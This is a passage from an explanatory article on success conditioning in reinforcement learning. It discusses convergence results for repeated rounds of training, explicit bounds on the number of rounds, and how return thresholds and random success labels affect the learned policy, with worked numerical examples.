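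The normalized method of Eysenbach and colleagues produces the same improving sequence without dropping the relabeled attempts. Dropping them leaves less data to learn from, and the first learner discards 48 of every 100 attempts in the second round. Eysenbach and colleagues studied this trade-off in a one-dimensional grid world by treating some outcomes as failures rather than successes at another task. This hurt when data were scarce and helped when they were plentiful.

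### What repeated rounds achieve

Some of the earlier negative results look better when the model is compared with the behavior policy. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example where no target return works, the model averages 0.5, which is 25 times the behavior policy's average of 0.02. A second round of training on fresh attempts would raise the average to 0.98.

Russo proved that no round makes the policy worse, but left open whether repeated rounds reach the best one. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) answers this for environments with finitely many states and actions. If every update is exact and the initial policy has some chance of success from every state, the success rate converges to the highest achievable with the actions that the initial policy sometimes takes. Actions that it never takes stay at zero probability. The theorem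 also covers rewards spread over many steps, under a technical condition that rules out, for example, endless loops of undiscounted reward.

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues had already proved convergence for a method that imitates actions in proportion to the reward that followed, in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021). Brun and Sun point out that this method has the same update as success conditioning, although the two proofs make somewhat different assumptions. In 2022, Štrupl and Faccio also helped to prove that the loop need not converge when relabeling is added.

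Brun and Sun's main addition is a set of explicit bounds on the number of rounds. For a single choice between actions, let D be the initial probability of the best action and E the ratio of its average reward to that of the second-best action. The policy is within ε of the best after k rounds if k is at least the smaller of

log((1 − D)/(D · ε)) / log E and log(1/D) / ε

For Russo's two nearly equal actions and ε = 0.001, this gives 346 rounds. Direct calculation shows that 110 are enough, which is still a lot for choosing between two actions.

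For longer discounted tasks, the bound grows like 1/ε^p, where p can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and, under the initial policy, every state has some action with a value of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Brun and Sun's formula then allows p to be as high as 98, so for ε = 0.1 the bound exceeds 10^97 rounds. This is a worst-case bound, and they note that typical problems may need far fewer rounds. Standard methods that compute values need a number of rounds proportional only to log(1/ε). Brun and Sun argue that slow change also helps by avoiding abrupt shifts in behavior and keeping the agent trying different actions.

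That advantage is less certain with limited data. If the behavior policy takes the best action 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts contain no example of it. A model that fits those attempts exactly will never take the action again. Brun and Sun's proofs assume exact values and don't establish how many attempts each round needs.

### Return thresholds and random labels

Success conditioning needs a yes-or-no criterion, but many tasks produce a return. A common solution is to count an attempt as successful if its return exceeds a threshold. Russo treats the threshold as a proxy for the real objective and asks how much the average return improves when the model imitates attempts selected by the proxy. His comparison is with a faithful criterion, one whose success rate rises and falls with the average return. Proposition 7.1 gives the ratio of the two improvements from changing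 one action:

improvement with proxy / improvement with faithful criterion = √(Ĩ(s) / I(s)) · correlation

Ĩ is the action-influence for the proxy. The correlation is between an action's average return and its chance of passing the threshold, over actions drawn from π₀. A high threshold can separate the actions more sharply, which raises the first factor, but the correlation can become negative if passing the threshold depends mostly on luck.

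This happens in Yang and colleagues' choice between a certain 10 and a 1% chance of 100. If the behavior policy takes each option half the time, it averages 5.5. With a threshold of 50, only winning gambles count as successes. The threshold raises the action-influence from 0.67 to 1, but the correlation is −1, so the ratio is −1.22. The faithful criterion would raise the average by 3.7. The threshold lowers it by 4.5 because the model always gambles.

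Russo's larger example has 100 actions, which the behavior policy takes equally often. One special action has returns concentrated around 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but their returns are mostly close to 0 or 1, and some are more volatile than others. The behavior policy averages 0.504. From the distributions Russo gives, one round has these results:

| Criterion for success | Probability of special action afterwards | Average return afterwards |
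|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Return above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Return above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

The special action passes the threshold of 0.8 in 92% of attempts, and the others pass in about 30%, so this threshold works better than the faithful criterion. But at a threshold of 0.99, the special action passes only 1.5% of the time. The most volatile actions pass about 14% of the time, and the model learns to prefer them.

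Russo's faithful criterion is a random label. The program scales all returns to between 0 and 1, then labels each attempt a success with probability equal to its scaled return, drawing the label once and keeping it. An action's chance of being labeled a success is then its average scaled return, so the guarantee against getting worse applies to the average return. In 2022, Eysenbach and colleagues used a similar construction, in which a state counts as a success with probability equal to its reward.

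With random labels, a payment of 10 in Yang and colleagues' example counts as a success 10% of the time, and a payment of 100 always does. The model takes the certain payment 91% of the time and earns 9.2 on average. But this result depends on the range of possible returns. If a rare accident could cost 900, the scaled averages of the two options would be 0.91 and 0.901, and one round would raise the model's average return only from 5.5 to 5.52.

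Random labels don't stop the model from gambling either. With only the last two actions in Paster and colleagues' example, the model chooses between a gamble that pays 1 or −6 and a sure payment of 1. On the scaled range, a return of 1 always counts as a success and a return of −6 never does. The model therefore still gambles a third of the time and loses 0.17 on average. This is better than the behavior policy's average loss of 0.75, as the theorem guarantees, but always taking the sure payment would earn 1.
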